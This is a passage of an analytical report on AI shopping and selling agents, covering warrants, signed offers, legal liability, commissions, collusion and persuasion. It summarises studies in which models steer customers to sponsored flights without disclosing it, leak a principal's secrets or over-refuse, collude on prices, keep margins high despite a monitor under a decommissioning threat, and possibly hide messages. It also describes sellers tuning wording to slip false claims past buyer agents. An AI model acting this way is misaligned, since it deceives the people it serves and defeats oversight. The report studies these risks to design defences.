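*Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI* (Mehta, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of warrants with 250 people over about 5,000 rounds of product sales. Lei and colleagues say that language models played the sellers. However, a working paper by the same researchers, *Truth Warrants Increase Economic Value and Accelerate Product Sales in Digital Marketplaces* (2025), apparently describes the same experiment with seven scripted sellers. One script was always honest, one always cheated, and others switched between the two. If the sellers were scripted, the experiment shows how people respond to warrants but not whether warrants deter AI sellers.

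Each participant could buy up to three of seven products per round. Half saw only sellers' ratings, while the other half also saw which claims had a warrant. A good product was worth 14 points to the buyer and a bad one 6. Products cost 10 points without a warrant and 12 with one, and the stake of 8 points covered the difference in value between a good product and a bad one.

People bought warranted products more often than unwarranted ones. For a seller with a net rating of zero, the working paper's regression implies average sales of 0.37 units per round in the market without warrants. In the market with warrants, it implies 0.49 for a warranted product and 0.19 for an unwarranted one. Warranted products also sold for the first time about three rounds sooner. The working paper concludes that a warrant raises sales nearly twice as much as ratings do, but this compares having a warrant with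 a one-unit rise in rating, and the two are hard to put on the same scale.

Buyers in the market with warrants ended up worse off. They had the same budget but paid 20% more for warranted products, and total sales were 11.4% lower. Some also challenged true claims in the hope of winning the stake and lost the fee.

A buyer agent could have worked out when the higher price was worth paying. The buyer gained 4 points from an unwarranted product if the claim was true and lost 4 if it was false, while a warranted product gave 2 points either way, ignoring the fee. The warrant was therefore worth buying only if more than a quarter of unwarranted claims were false.

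The experiment also used a judge that never made a mistake, not the anonymous jury of users that the researchers envision. A real jury would sometimes take an honest seller's stake or let a liar keep one. According to an article from AEI, an American think tank, a warrant may also make a false claim seem more credible until somebody challenges it.

### Claims without a warrant

Sellers can decline to post a warrant, so the scheme depends on how buyers treat unwarranted claims. Lei and colleagues describe an equilibrium with the same unravelling, but with a stake in place of proof. Buyers reject any claim of high quality that has no warrant and challenge every false claim that has one. Honest sellers then post warrants because they get their stake back, and liars gain nothing from claiming high quality, with or without a warrant.

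If buyers pay full price for products whose claims carry no warrant, dishonest sellers won't stake anything. The GPT-4o buyers did pay full price, which wasn't necessarily foolish. In the ratings-only market, about 17% of the products sold as high quality were counterfeits, so buying a product with that label still gained a buyer $2.60 on average. A single buyer who refused all such products would have given up that gain without changing what sellers did.

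As with audits, a company could commit all its buyer agents to one rule. The agents might value a laptop sold without a warrant as if its battery were worn, rather than refuse the seller's claim outright. The rule should be milder while warrants are new, because many honest sellers won't yet have access to them, so a missing warrant will be weak evidence about the battery.

### Claims that delivery does not settle

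In both experiments, buyers learned a product's true quality as soon as they bought it. Buyers can check the battery claim roughly that soon, but not a credence claim such as "all worn parts were replaced".

A larger stake can pay for a more expensive investigation. Suppose a technician charges $35 to open the laptop. With a $50 stake, a buyer would pay for the inspection only if the chance of a lie were above 70%. If the stake were $350, a 10% chance would be enough.

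But a large stake also makes the judge's mistakes expensive. If buyers challenged every such claim and the judge wrongly upheld 5% of challenges to true claims, a $350 stake would cost an honest refurbisher $17.50 per laptop on average, more than its $10 profit. The judge might make mistakes fairly often, because an old fan looks much the same whether the refurbisher kept it or fitted a used replacement.

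Staking money on something the buyer can observe may be better. In Erlei and Meub's simulated markets, every consumer visited an expert when the expert had to solve the problem. A refurbisher could likewise promise to pay if the laptop overheats or breaks down within two years. The buyer still wouldn't know which parts were new, but would have some protection against problems caused by old ones.

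### Showing what the seller said

A buyer may be able to prove that the battery is worn but not that the seller agent promised a good one. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) examined what evidence of an offer's terms a buyer agent would have when it decides to buy. They visited the websites of an airline, a resort, a hotel and a subscription service that ships hardware. For each, they wrote a shopping instruction with a named product, a fixed budget and a refund condition.

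None of the four websites gave enough information to confirm that an offer met its instruction. One page of the airline's site said customers could cancel within 24 hours without penalty, but another said part of the fare was not refundable. The hotel disclosed a mandatory nightly fee for its default dates but not for the dates in the instruction. The resort didn't state whether its price included tax, but its cancellation terms were clear enough for the agent to reject the offer.

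For every term the websites did settle, the only evidence was the agent's own record of what it saw. No merchant provided a signed offer before purchase. The visits stopped before checkout. A completed order might have produced better evidence, but too late for an agent deciding whether to buy. The study also rests on a single visit to each merchant, and an AI assistant rated the results.

The table, adapted from de Valois-Franklin and colleagues, gives the most that each kind of record can establish.

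| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The buyer agent's own log | The agent reports having seen the terms |
| An offer signed by the merchant | The merchant committed to the terms |
| A copy made by an independent witness | The merchant displayed the terms at a certain time |
| The payment company's record | The amount, the merchant, the time and the payment status |
| The delivery company's scan | The parcel arrived, and when |

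A signed offer prevents the refurbisher from denying that it made the battery claim, but none of these records shows whether the claim is true. A challenge therefore needs both the signed offer and a failed battery test.

The agent's own log is weak evidence because the buyer's side could have altered it. Storing a digital fingerprint of the agent's copy of the page would reveal later changes to the copy, but would not by itself prove when the agent made the copy or that the page came from the seller.

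Some payment standards already use signatures. The Agent Payments Protocol, for example, requires the merchant to sign the checkout it offers. But if the signed checkout lists only "refurbished laptop, $480", it won't cover a promise the seller agent made in conversation about the battery. The buyer agent should therefore ask the seller to include its important claims in the signed offer, and treat any claim the seller won't sign as it would a claim without a warrant.

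### Responsibility for a seller agent's statements

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip, which the airline's policy did not allow. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees.

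Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In a sale between agents, the buyer agent's log would have to serve as that evidence. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the tribunal did not expect a customer to check one part of the site against another. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it is unclear whether a court would be as forgiving towards a buyer agent, which can compare two pages in seconds.

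Consumer-protection law can also apply when nobody meant to deceive. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive practices in commerce. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decision. A refurbisher therefore can't excuse a false battery claim by saying its language model generated it by mistake. It is less clear how to apply the test to a statement that only a buyer agent reads.

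A hotel page can comply with price-disclosure law and still leave a buyer agent unable to tell whether a room fits its budget. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues cite a US rule that has required sellers of short-term lodging and event tickets to advertise total prices since May 2025. The advertised total can leave out government charges as long as the seller discloses them before the customer agrees to pay.

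Legal action is also slow and expensive for a $50 loss, and the buyer has to be able to find the business. Riedl and Desai explain that agency law encourages human agents to disclose whom they represent, so that liability falls on the right party, and argue that AI agents in online commerce should do the same. Before paying, a buyer agent could ask for the registered name and address of the business behind the seller agent and check them against a public register. If the seller agent won't provide them, the buyer agent should insist on a stake large enough to cover the whole loss, or buy elsewhere.

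## Collusion and divided loyalty

A stake or a signed offer protects a shopper only if the buyer agent asks for it and objects when the claim is false. The agent's provider may profit from its silence, or the agent may miss the problem for the same reason the seller agent did. The shopper gets a bad deal either way, but the causes differ, and so do the remedies. There are four separate problems:

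- Paid advice: sellers pay the company that provides the buyer agent, for example through a commission.
- Side deals: the buyer agent and the seller agent strike a bargain at the expense of one of their principals.
- Seller coordination: agents of rival sellers keep prices high together.
- Shared errors: both agents run on the same model and make the same mistake, without any agreement.

### The price of silence

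*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1986) models a principal who hires a supervisor to watch another party. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the supervised party would like to hide. The supervisor can conceal this evidence but can't forge any, and the supervised party can offer the supervisor money to stay silent.

Let *S* be what the supervised party gains if the supervisor suppresses the evidence, and *R* the supervisor's reward for reporting it. A secret payment usually loses some of its value because the two sides have to hide it and may get caught, so let *k* be the share that remains. The supervised party will pay at most *S*, which is worth *kS* to the supervisor. The principal therefore prevents collusion by setting *R* to at least *kS*.

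In a laptop sale, the shopper is the principal, the buyer agent's provider is the supervisor, and the refurbisher is the supervised party. Suppose the buyer agent discovers that the battery is worn. As in the earlier auditing example, if the sale goes through anyway, the refurbisher makes $30 and the shopper loses $50. If each dollar the refurbisher secretly pays is worth 80 cents to the provider, the provider can gain up to $24 by staying silent. The shopper would therefore have to promise the provider at least $24 for reporting a bad battery, which is still less than the $50 loss.

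Now suppose the refurbisher openly pays the provider a 2.5% commission, or $12 on a $480 laptop. The refurbisher has $18 left to offer in secret, which is worth $14.40 to the provider. The provider now earns $26.40 in total if it stays silent.

The difference is larger when the law makes bribery risky. If each dollar paid in secret were worth only 20 cents, silence would be worth $6 without a commission and $15.60 with one. A commission works like a side payment that nobody has to hide, so rules against bribery don't reduce its value.

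A commission does less harm if every seller pays the same rate, because the provider then loses it only when the shopper buys nothing. If three in four shoppers who hear about the bad battery choose another laptop at a similar price and the fourth buys nothing, an honest report costs the provider an average of $3 in commission instead of $12. The provider still has a reason to encourage shoppers to buy something, and to favour expensive laptops.

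A provider that earns $24 for each fault it reports might also be tempted to invent faults. Tirole's model rules this out by assuming that the supervisor can't forge evidence. To guard against it, the shopper should pay only for reports backed by evidence, such as a signed battery reading. This works poorly for credence claims, such as the one about replaced parts.

### Paid advice

The best evidence that payments from sellers can distort an agent's advice comes from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington. The study tested 23 language models as flight-booking assistants. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsoring airline's flight cost almost twice as much as the other. The models' instructions suggested favouring sponsors but did not require it.

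Eighteen of the models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

In a second experiment, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor, but the models often brought up a sponsored flight. When they did, they failed to disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about features such as price, duration or stopovers, so checking each factual claim against a record would not have exposed the bias in what the models recommended and left out.

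The assistant in these tests worked for a booking site, so the results apply most directly to a buyer agent whose provider takes commissions and mentions its sponsors in the agent's instructions. The results don't show how often providers write such instructions.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the ticket price changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's stated wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points.

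In Tirole's model, a bigger payment buys more silence. This language model barely responded to the size of the payment, perhaps because the company receives the money instead. A higher commission gives the company a stronger reason to write instructions that favour sponsors, so shoppers have more reason to worry about who wrote the model's instructions than about whether the model itself responds to larger payments.

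Maier and colleagues also found an easy defence. When the customer asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight only 1% of the time, and the two OpenAI models never did. This worked because the model had both prices and the flights differed mainly in price. A table would not help a laptop shopper if the agent left out the battery's condition.

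### Side deals

A human purchasing manager might accept a kickback from a supplier. An AI agent has no use for the money, but training could give it another motive for a side deal. If a buyer agent's developer rewards it for completed purchases and a seller agent's developer rewards it for completed sales, both agents earn more reward by closing quickly, even if the price is bad for one principal. The refurbisher could lose as easily as the shopper, for example if its agent gives a $50 discount just to finish the sale.

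Side deals between people are hard to enforce because no court will uphold them. Hadfield and Koh describe theoretical work in which agents that can read each other's source code can cooperate even in a single encounter where each would normally betray the other. They can do this because each can make its cooperation depend on how the other's program works. Two shopping agents with this ability could make a side deal that neither could break. Agents may also be able to hide messages to each other in ordinary text, which would make a deal harder to find in their logs.

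There is little direct evidence of such deals between buyer and seller agents. The closest experiments test whether an agent protects its principal from the other side when nobody offers it a reward for disloyalty. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) gives the example of an agent selling a used car. The owner is asking $15,000, would accept $12,000, and wants both this minimum and her eagerness to sell kept secret. The buyer asks for the lowest price, and the agent says $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, and the agent accepts and adds that the owner is "pretty motivated".

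Their test, PrincipalBench, contains 75 tasks of this kind, some of which check for the opposite mistake, refusing the principal's own reasonable requests. Of 13 models, nine failed in at most about 20% of trials on the core tasks. Three failed in more than half, almost always because they refused too much. On tasks written later, the more selective models leaked a secret in 18% of trials and revealed a private limit in 9%. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills for consumers.

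Li and Shi tried to reduce these failures with written rules and further training, but reducing leaks also increased refusals. A shopper can avoid part of this trade-off by not telling the agent their highest price. The agent then can't reveal it, but will have to ask the shopper before accepting an offer.

A side deal might not show up in such tests. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns an agent's legal duties into events that software can detect in a log. It counts a breach of loyalty when the agent commits the principal to terms worse than the principal's current limit. If a shopper sets a limit of $500 and the agent pays $480 for a laptop it could have had for $430, the agent has stayed within the limit. The benchmark separately reports how much value the principal gained, and that figure would be the place to look for such a deal.

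### Sellers that coordinate

Comparing offers is one of the easiest ways for a buyer agent to check a price. The comparison fails if all the sellers have raised their prices together, because each high quote makes the others look normal. Sellers can collude this way without an explicit agreement. Each may keep its price high because it expects that cutting it would start a price war.

Suppose two refurbishers each earn $300 a week at a high price. One that undercuts the other earns $500 for a week, after which both cut prices and earn $100 a week from then on. Undercutting brings an extra $200 now and costs $200 in every later week. If a seller values each week's profit at *δ* times the previous week's, it keeps the price high as long as *δ* is at least

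(500 − 300) / (500 − 100) = 0.5.

Both sellers have to be this patient, since either can start the price war. Each also has to notice when the other cheats. If one refurbisher has only a 50% chance of noticing, the other must be more patient to resist undercutting, with a *δ* of at least 0.67.

Fish and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, showed that language models can arrive at collusive prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarizes the experiment. Two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. They couldn't communicate, and their instructions didn't mention coordination, but their prices soon rose above the competitive level. In their written plans, the agents expressed concern about price wars.

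Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, asked whether this collusion survives when the sellers differ. They used open-weight DeepSeek-R1 models and told some to maximize profit over a long period ("patient") and others over a short one ("myopic"). The table also includes Q-learning, a simpler program that learns prices by trial and error.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
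|---|---|
| Two patient models | 22% |
| One patient and one myopic model | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| One patient model and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient models | 36% |
| Four patient models | 11% |
| Five patient models | 3% |

The results for patience and data fit the calculation above. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the final price, because the smaller model followed the larger one.

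Lee compared the cheapest models from four companies, run with little or no reasoning, in markets of four sellers. When all four sellers ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, they captured 79% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. The figure was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek. Sellers using GPT-5 nano captured none of it because their prices drifted so high that customers stopped buying.

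Mixing the models did not reduce collusion on average. Markets that mixed Gemini with other models were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets, because Gemini opened with a high price and the others settled just below it. Only markets with one seller from each company were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee reports that *Institutional AI* (2026) found much the same with pairs of sellers. In that study, outside enforcement reduced collusion, but telling the models not to collude did not.

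Together, these experiments suggest that collusion weakens when sellers have different goals or information, but not reliably when they differ only in the models they run on. A market where every refurbisher uses a different AI company may therefore still have inflated prices. The number of sellers may matter more. Keppo and colleagues found little collusion among five sellers, so looking beyond the first two or three shops helps a buyer agent.

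Sellers have more ways to coordinate when they can talk. In Vending-Bench Arena, one agent emailed a rival to propose common snack prices. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied five AI sellers and five AI buyers trading metal over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In most versions of the experiment, the sellers could message one another.

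Messages led sellers to coordinate more and ask for higher prices, but the effect on actual trades was small. The average price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, and the margins of error overlap. Sellers earned less in total when they could exchange messages, probably because they held out for prices that buyers refused.

A message from the chief executive had a much larger effect. It threatened to decommission sellers that did not keep their profit margins healthy, and the average price rose to $96.26. A buyer who would have gained $10 at the competitive price gained less than $4. Agrawal and colleagues also added an overseer that read the sellers' messages and could restrict them. The overseer lowered the average price to $86.24 when there was no message from the executive, but when there was one, the price was still $96.16. The models, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old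 by now, but the result is a reason for caution about relying on a monitor when sellers have strong instructions to protect their margins.

All of these experiments are about prices. Sellers could in principle also coordinate to withhold information, for instance if every refurbisher stopped providing battery reports. A refurbisher with good batteries would be tempted to provide reports anyway, much as a colluding seller is tempted to undercut the others, and a buyer agent that pays more for proof would increase the temptation.

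A marketplace and its sellers can also harm buyers without coordinating. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulated a platform that ranks products and six sellers that write descriptions and bid for prominence. The platform and sellers each learned by trial and error what earned them the most. The shopping agent was a formula with biases similar to those researchers have measured in language models, such as a preference for products near the top of a list.

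When only the sellers learned, consumers' gains rose by about 10%, because the better sellers could afford better descriptions and the platform still ranked by quality. When only the platform learned, it began selling the top positions and consumers' gains fell by 27%. When both learned, the loss was 37%. The preference for certain positions caused most of this harm. When only the bias toward polished descriptions remained, consumers ended up better off than in a market without manipulation. A buyer agent could try to get the same benefit by reading the search results several times in random orders, which would take some extra computing.

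### Shared errors

Two agents can also fail together when both are trying to be honest. Suppose a refurbisher's diagnostic log shows "90%" for a battery's current charge. The seller agent misreads this as 90% of the original capacity. The buyer agent asks for the log, misreads it the same way, and tells the shopper that the evidence supports the claim. The shopper gets a worn battery, and the refurbisher has to handle a refund.

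If the seller and buyer agents each misread 10% of logs independently, about 1 laptop in 100 gets past both with a false claim. If both run on the same model and the buyer agent repeats 60% of the seller agent's errors, the figure rises to 6 in 100. The buyer agent still misreads only 10% of logs, so an ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the shared errors.

Several studies find that language models share errors, although none of them tested buyer and seller agents. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they are more likely to pick the same wrong answer if they share a developer or base architecture, or if both are accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable. Better models make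 fewer mistakes, but a second model may miss a larger share of those that remain.

Asking more questions may not expose a shared error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models share an error consistently, they never contradict each other, so checking for disagreement finds nothing. In the battery example, if the buyer agent asked the seller agent to explain the figure, the explanation would match the buyer agent's own misreading.

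Two agents running on the same model do not necessarily bargain in each other's favour. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports that most models closed more deals with opponents from their own series, which could be good or bad for their principals. But in *Used Car Salesbots?*, after researchers trained one model to play both sides, prices moved in the seller's favour and the two copies closed fewer deals than before.

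### Remedies and what they cost

If only buyers pay the provider, it has no commission to lose by reporting a bad battery. Buyers' fees then have to replace the commissions. A buyer who makes five purchases a year, each of which would have earned the provider a $12 commission, would need to pay $5 a month. Someone who buys a laptop every four years and little else probably won't pay that, and may choose a free agent that takes commissions.

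A subscription also doesn't meet Tirole's condition by itself, because the refurbisher could still offer a secret payment worth $24. The provider has to lose at least that much by staying silent. If a subscriber is worth $80 in future profit, and 30% of subscribers who get a worn battery find out and cancel, silence costs the provider an average of $24, just enough to meet the condition. The threat of cancellation does little to prevent collusion over credence claims, which buyers can't easily check even after the purchase.

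Telling a model to serve the customer is easier but unreliable when its instructions also mention sponsors. In the flight experiment, Wu and colleagues told the models to act only in the customer's interest. Many then recommended the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini usually recommended it more often. A provider that wants impartial advice should keep sponsorship out of the model's instructions.

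Disclosing commissions costs almost nothing, but it may not change what people buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two experiments in which 2,012 people chose an e-book to keep. A random fifth of the books were sponsored. When an ordinary search page placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot tried to persuade them.

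In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and put a "Sponsored" label on each. The share fell only to 55.5%, and the difference was not statistically significant. People's average score at identifying the promoted books rose only from 18% to 35%. Salvi and colleagues told the chatbot to persuade, which goes further than a commission alone would. People may also be less careful when choosing a book than when making a $480 purchase. Still, a label is weak protection against an adviser that is actively selling. Fixed code should add the label, rather than the model, because the models in the flight study often left the sponsorship out.

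Using a different model from the seller's is meant to reduce shared errors, but the buyer agent first has to find out which model the seller uses, and the alternative may be slower, more expensive or less accurate. The benefit is also uncertain. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that language models acting as judges make errors that are about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. This seems to conflict with the finding that models from one developer share more errors. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a company would have to test its own pair of models on claims with known answers. Measuring the battery with a diagnostic program is safer than asking any second model to read the same log.

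Independent spot checks can reveal biased advice even when the provider keeps its commissions secret. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) demonstrates one method. A simulated traveller considered the same travel package twice, once after a message from an assistant that knew about commissions and once after a plain list of facts. In 143 borderline cases, the assistant's message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model as the traveller and 3.5 with another, though the second result was not statistically significant on its own. The effect would probably be smaller for ordinary bookings, where the traveller is less undecided.

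An auditor can run a simpler check on an agent already on the market. The auditor gives it 100 requests, each with two equally good laptops at the same price, and decides at random which laptop pays the commission. An unbiased agent should recommend the laptop that pays about 50 times. It would recommend that laptop 60 or more times in only about 3% of such tests, so a result that high is good evidence of bias. At 10 cents a request, the test costs $10, which buyers could share, as with other audits.

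The auditor's test requests should come from ordinary accounts, as anonymous test purchases do, so that the provider can't recognize them. If the provider or its sellers pay the auditor, the auditor has the same reason to stay silent as the buyer agent it is checking.

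## The race between persuasion and scrutiny

A buyer agent that acts in the shopper's interest and runs on a different model from the seller's can still accept a pitch that the seller has tested on the agent's model. AI companies rent out their models to almost anyone, so a seller can often use the same model that runs its customers' agents. The seller can write hundreds of versions of a claim and use the ones the model accepts. The buyer agent's developer can collect these versions and train the agent to reject them, but the seller can then test new ones.

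Suppose only 1 wording in 100 gets a false battery claim past a particular buyer agent. A seller that tries 300 wordings has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. At 5 cents a try, the search costs $15, and the seller can reuse the successful wording on every shopper who uses the same agent.

Practice like this can make a check almost useless. In the earlier calculation, a laptop that passed the battery test had a 93.3% chance of having a good battery, because only 20% of bad batteries passed. Wording can't change the result of a physical test, but suppose the check is instead a model reading the seller's report and answers, with the same error rates. If practice raises the share of false claims that pass from 20% to 80%, a laptop that passes has only a 77.6% chance of having a good battery, compared with 74.5% before the check.

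If a good battery is worth $100 to the shopper, a passed check used to justify paying $19 more and now justifies about $3. A buyer agent that hasn't noticed the change will overpay by about $16 per laptop. Once buyers notice, honest sellers lose too, because passing the check no longer raises their price by much.

### Rewriting one description

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how much a seller can gain from a single rewrite. They built a mock online shop, ACES, which shows eight products at a time with details taken from Amazon. An AI buyer had to choose a good product for somebody with no particular requirements. It made 200 choices in each of eight categories, such as mousepads and toothpaste, with the products in random positions.

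The researchers then picked one product at random from those that had sold at least once. A seller agent received the product's features and its competitors' market shares, and rewrote the description to appeal to the AI buyer. It was instructed not to invent features. The buyer then repeated the same 200 choices with only that description changed.

| AI buyer | Average gain in market share, in points | Largest gain, in points |
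|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 | 15.4 (toilet paper) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 | 21.8 (mousepad) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 | 23.6 (phone cover) |

About three-quarters of the rewrites made no statistically significant difference, but the rest had large effects. A gain of 23.6 percentage points would nearly triple the sales of an average product, since an equal share among eight products is 12.5%.

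The seller agent was supposed to achieve this without lying, so a buyer agent could have verified every statement in the new description and still changed its choice. Such a change is less clearly harmful to the shopper than one caused by a false battery claim, since a better description may also help a buyer notice a feature that matters.

Each trial ended with one purchase, so one product could gain share only if the other seven together lost it. Allouah and colleagues did not test what happens when several sellers rewrite their descriptions at once. If all eight did, their average share would still be 12.5%, and each would have paid for the rewriting.

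A model update may also suddenly erase the advantage a seller gained by tuning its product descriptions, even if the developer didn't intend this. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the AI buyer's purchases shifted substantially between products, and its preference for the bottom row of the page became a preference for the top row. After an update like this, the seller has to test its descriptions again.

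### Models trained to win customers

A seller can train its model on what customers choose, rather than testing one description at a time. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examined whether such training makes a model less truthful, using two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model wrote pairs of sales pitches for 1,024 electronics products, and 20 simulated customers running on GPT-4o mini chose between the pitches in each pair.

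In one version of the training, the model learned from the pitches most customers preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict the customers' comments. The model's instructions were to stay truthful. El and Zou then had it write pitches for 1,024 products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches against the original product descriptions. The table gives the results.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Pitches with misrepresentation, before training | Pitches with misrepresentation, after training |
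|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, choices only | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, choices and comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, choices only | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, choices and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Misrepresentation rose by 6% to 57% in relative terms, but from a low base, so the increases amount to one to five more misleading pitches per 1,024. Llama's rate before training varied from 1.8% to 2.5% across three counts, a difference larger than either of its increases.

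El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and similar facts instead of by a biography. Misrepresentation rose again with both models and both kinds of training, so the direction of the effect is fairly consistent, although its size is uncertain. The experiment doesn't establish that lying won customers. In the table, Qwen had the largest increases in misrepresentation but made hardly any more sales.

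The step from persuasion to falsehood can be small. In one example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the case's material. After one kind of training, the pitch praised the case's "high-quality materials". After the other, it praised the "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description did not mention silicone.

The simulated customers saw only the two pitches, so making up a product's material could win a sale but never lose one. A buyer agent that checked the product on the manufacturer's website would change that incentive. El and Zou suggest that training on real customers, who can draw on outside knowledge, might produce less misrepresentation.

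Practising on simulated customers also helped the model persuade real people. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), almost the same as its win rate with simulated customers. El and Zou point out that the match should be even closer when the real buyer is also a language model.

### What sways an AI buyer

Sellers also want to know which marketing phrases are worth using, and *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured their value in dollars. A model chose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines with matching prices, ratings and specifications. One description had an extra sentence, such as "Only a few left in stock" or a claim that over 10,000 customers had chosen the product. The researchers raised that product's price in steps until the model chose it only half the time. The total increase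 is what the sentence is worth to the seller.

The experiment covered 113,472 trials on seven models, and the full set of sentences was tested on GPT-4o, an older model. At equal prices, six of the marketing cues each won at least 95% of the choices, so they looked equally strong. But the price increases that cancelled them out ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the same percentages applied to a $480 laptop, the weakest of the six would be worth about $8 to the seller and the strongest about $103.

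A model can reasonably consider a sales figure, because popularity can be a sign of quality, but it should check the figure before paying more because of it. The models' response to framing is harder to defend. When two descriptions gave the same return rate, one as 9 out of 10 buyers keeping the product and the other as 1 out of 10 returning it, a seller using the first could charge one of the largest premiums in the study.

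Allouah and colleagues tested badges and ratings in their mock shop. The table shows how these affected a product that the AI buyer would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge from the platform | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

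A warning that few items were left had no clear effect on two of these models and put off the third. Sabbah and Acar (2026) tested eight common promotions on four models in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article. They likewise found that scarcity warnings, along with crossed-out prices, had mixed or negative effects, and that only product ratings consistently influenced AI buyers as they do people. Buecheler and colleagues, however, found that a scarcity warning attracted GPT-4o, perhaps because the two products in their test were otherwise so similar that a minor advantage could decide the choice.

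If ratings sway buyer agents and scarcity warnings don't, a dishonest seller has a reason to stop writing warnings and start buying fake reviews. An "Overall Pick" badge is harder to obtain dishonestly because the platform awards it. Sellers will compete over whatever evidence buyer agents rely on, so it matters how hard that evidence is to fake.

### The race as a contest

A simple contest model can show how much effort each side would make. Suppose a refurbisher has a laptop that nobody would buy without a false claim about its battery. The refurbisher puts *x* units of effort into persuasion, the buyer agent puts *y* units into scrutiny, and the agent accepts the claim with probability *x*/(*x* + *y*). If the agent accepts it, the refurbisher gains *V* and the buyer loses *V*.

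If each unit costs $1, the refurbisher earns *Vx*/(*x* + *y*) − *x* on average. One more unit of persuasion adds about *Vy*/(*x* + *y*)² to its expected winnings, so the refurbisher stops adding units when this equals $1. The buyer agent stops when *Vx*/(*x* + *y*)² equals $1. Both conditions hold only if *x* and *y* are each *V*/4.

With a prize of $36, each side spends $9, for a total of half the prize, and the claim gets through half the time. The table shows how the result changes with each side's costs and with the number of buyers who receive the same message. The last column gives the average loss a buyer avoids, minus what the buyer spends on scrutiny.

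| Situation | Seller spends | Each buyer spends | False claim gets through | Each buyer's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal costs | $9 | $9 | 50% | $9 |
| Seller's unit cost halves | $8 | $8 | 67% | $4 |
| Buyer's unit cost halves | $8 | $8 | 33% | $16 |
| Both unit costs halve | $9 | $9 | 50% | $9 |
| One message to five buyers who check separately | $25 | $5 | 83% | $1 |
| One message to five buyers who share a check | $45 | $9 | 50% | $9 |

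When only the seller's costs halve, the seller buys twice as much effort as the buyer and wins twice as often. When both sides' costs halve, each puts in twice the effort for the same money, and the claim is as likely to get through as before. Cheaper AI therefore doesn't favour either side in this model unless it lowers one side's costs more than the other's.

A seller has an advantage when it can use one message on many buyers. It benefits from the effort it puts into a persuasive description with every customer who reads it, whereas buyers who check separately must each do their own checking. With *n* buyers, a false claim gets through with probability *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 83% for five buyers and 99% for 99.

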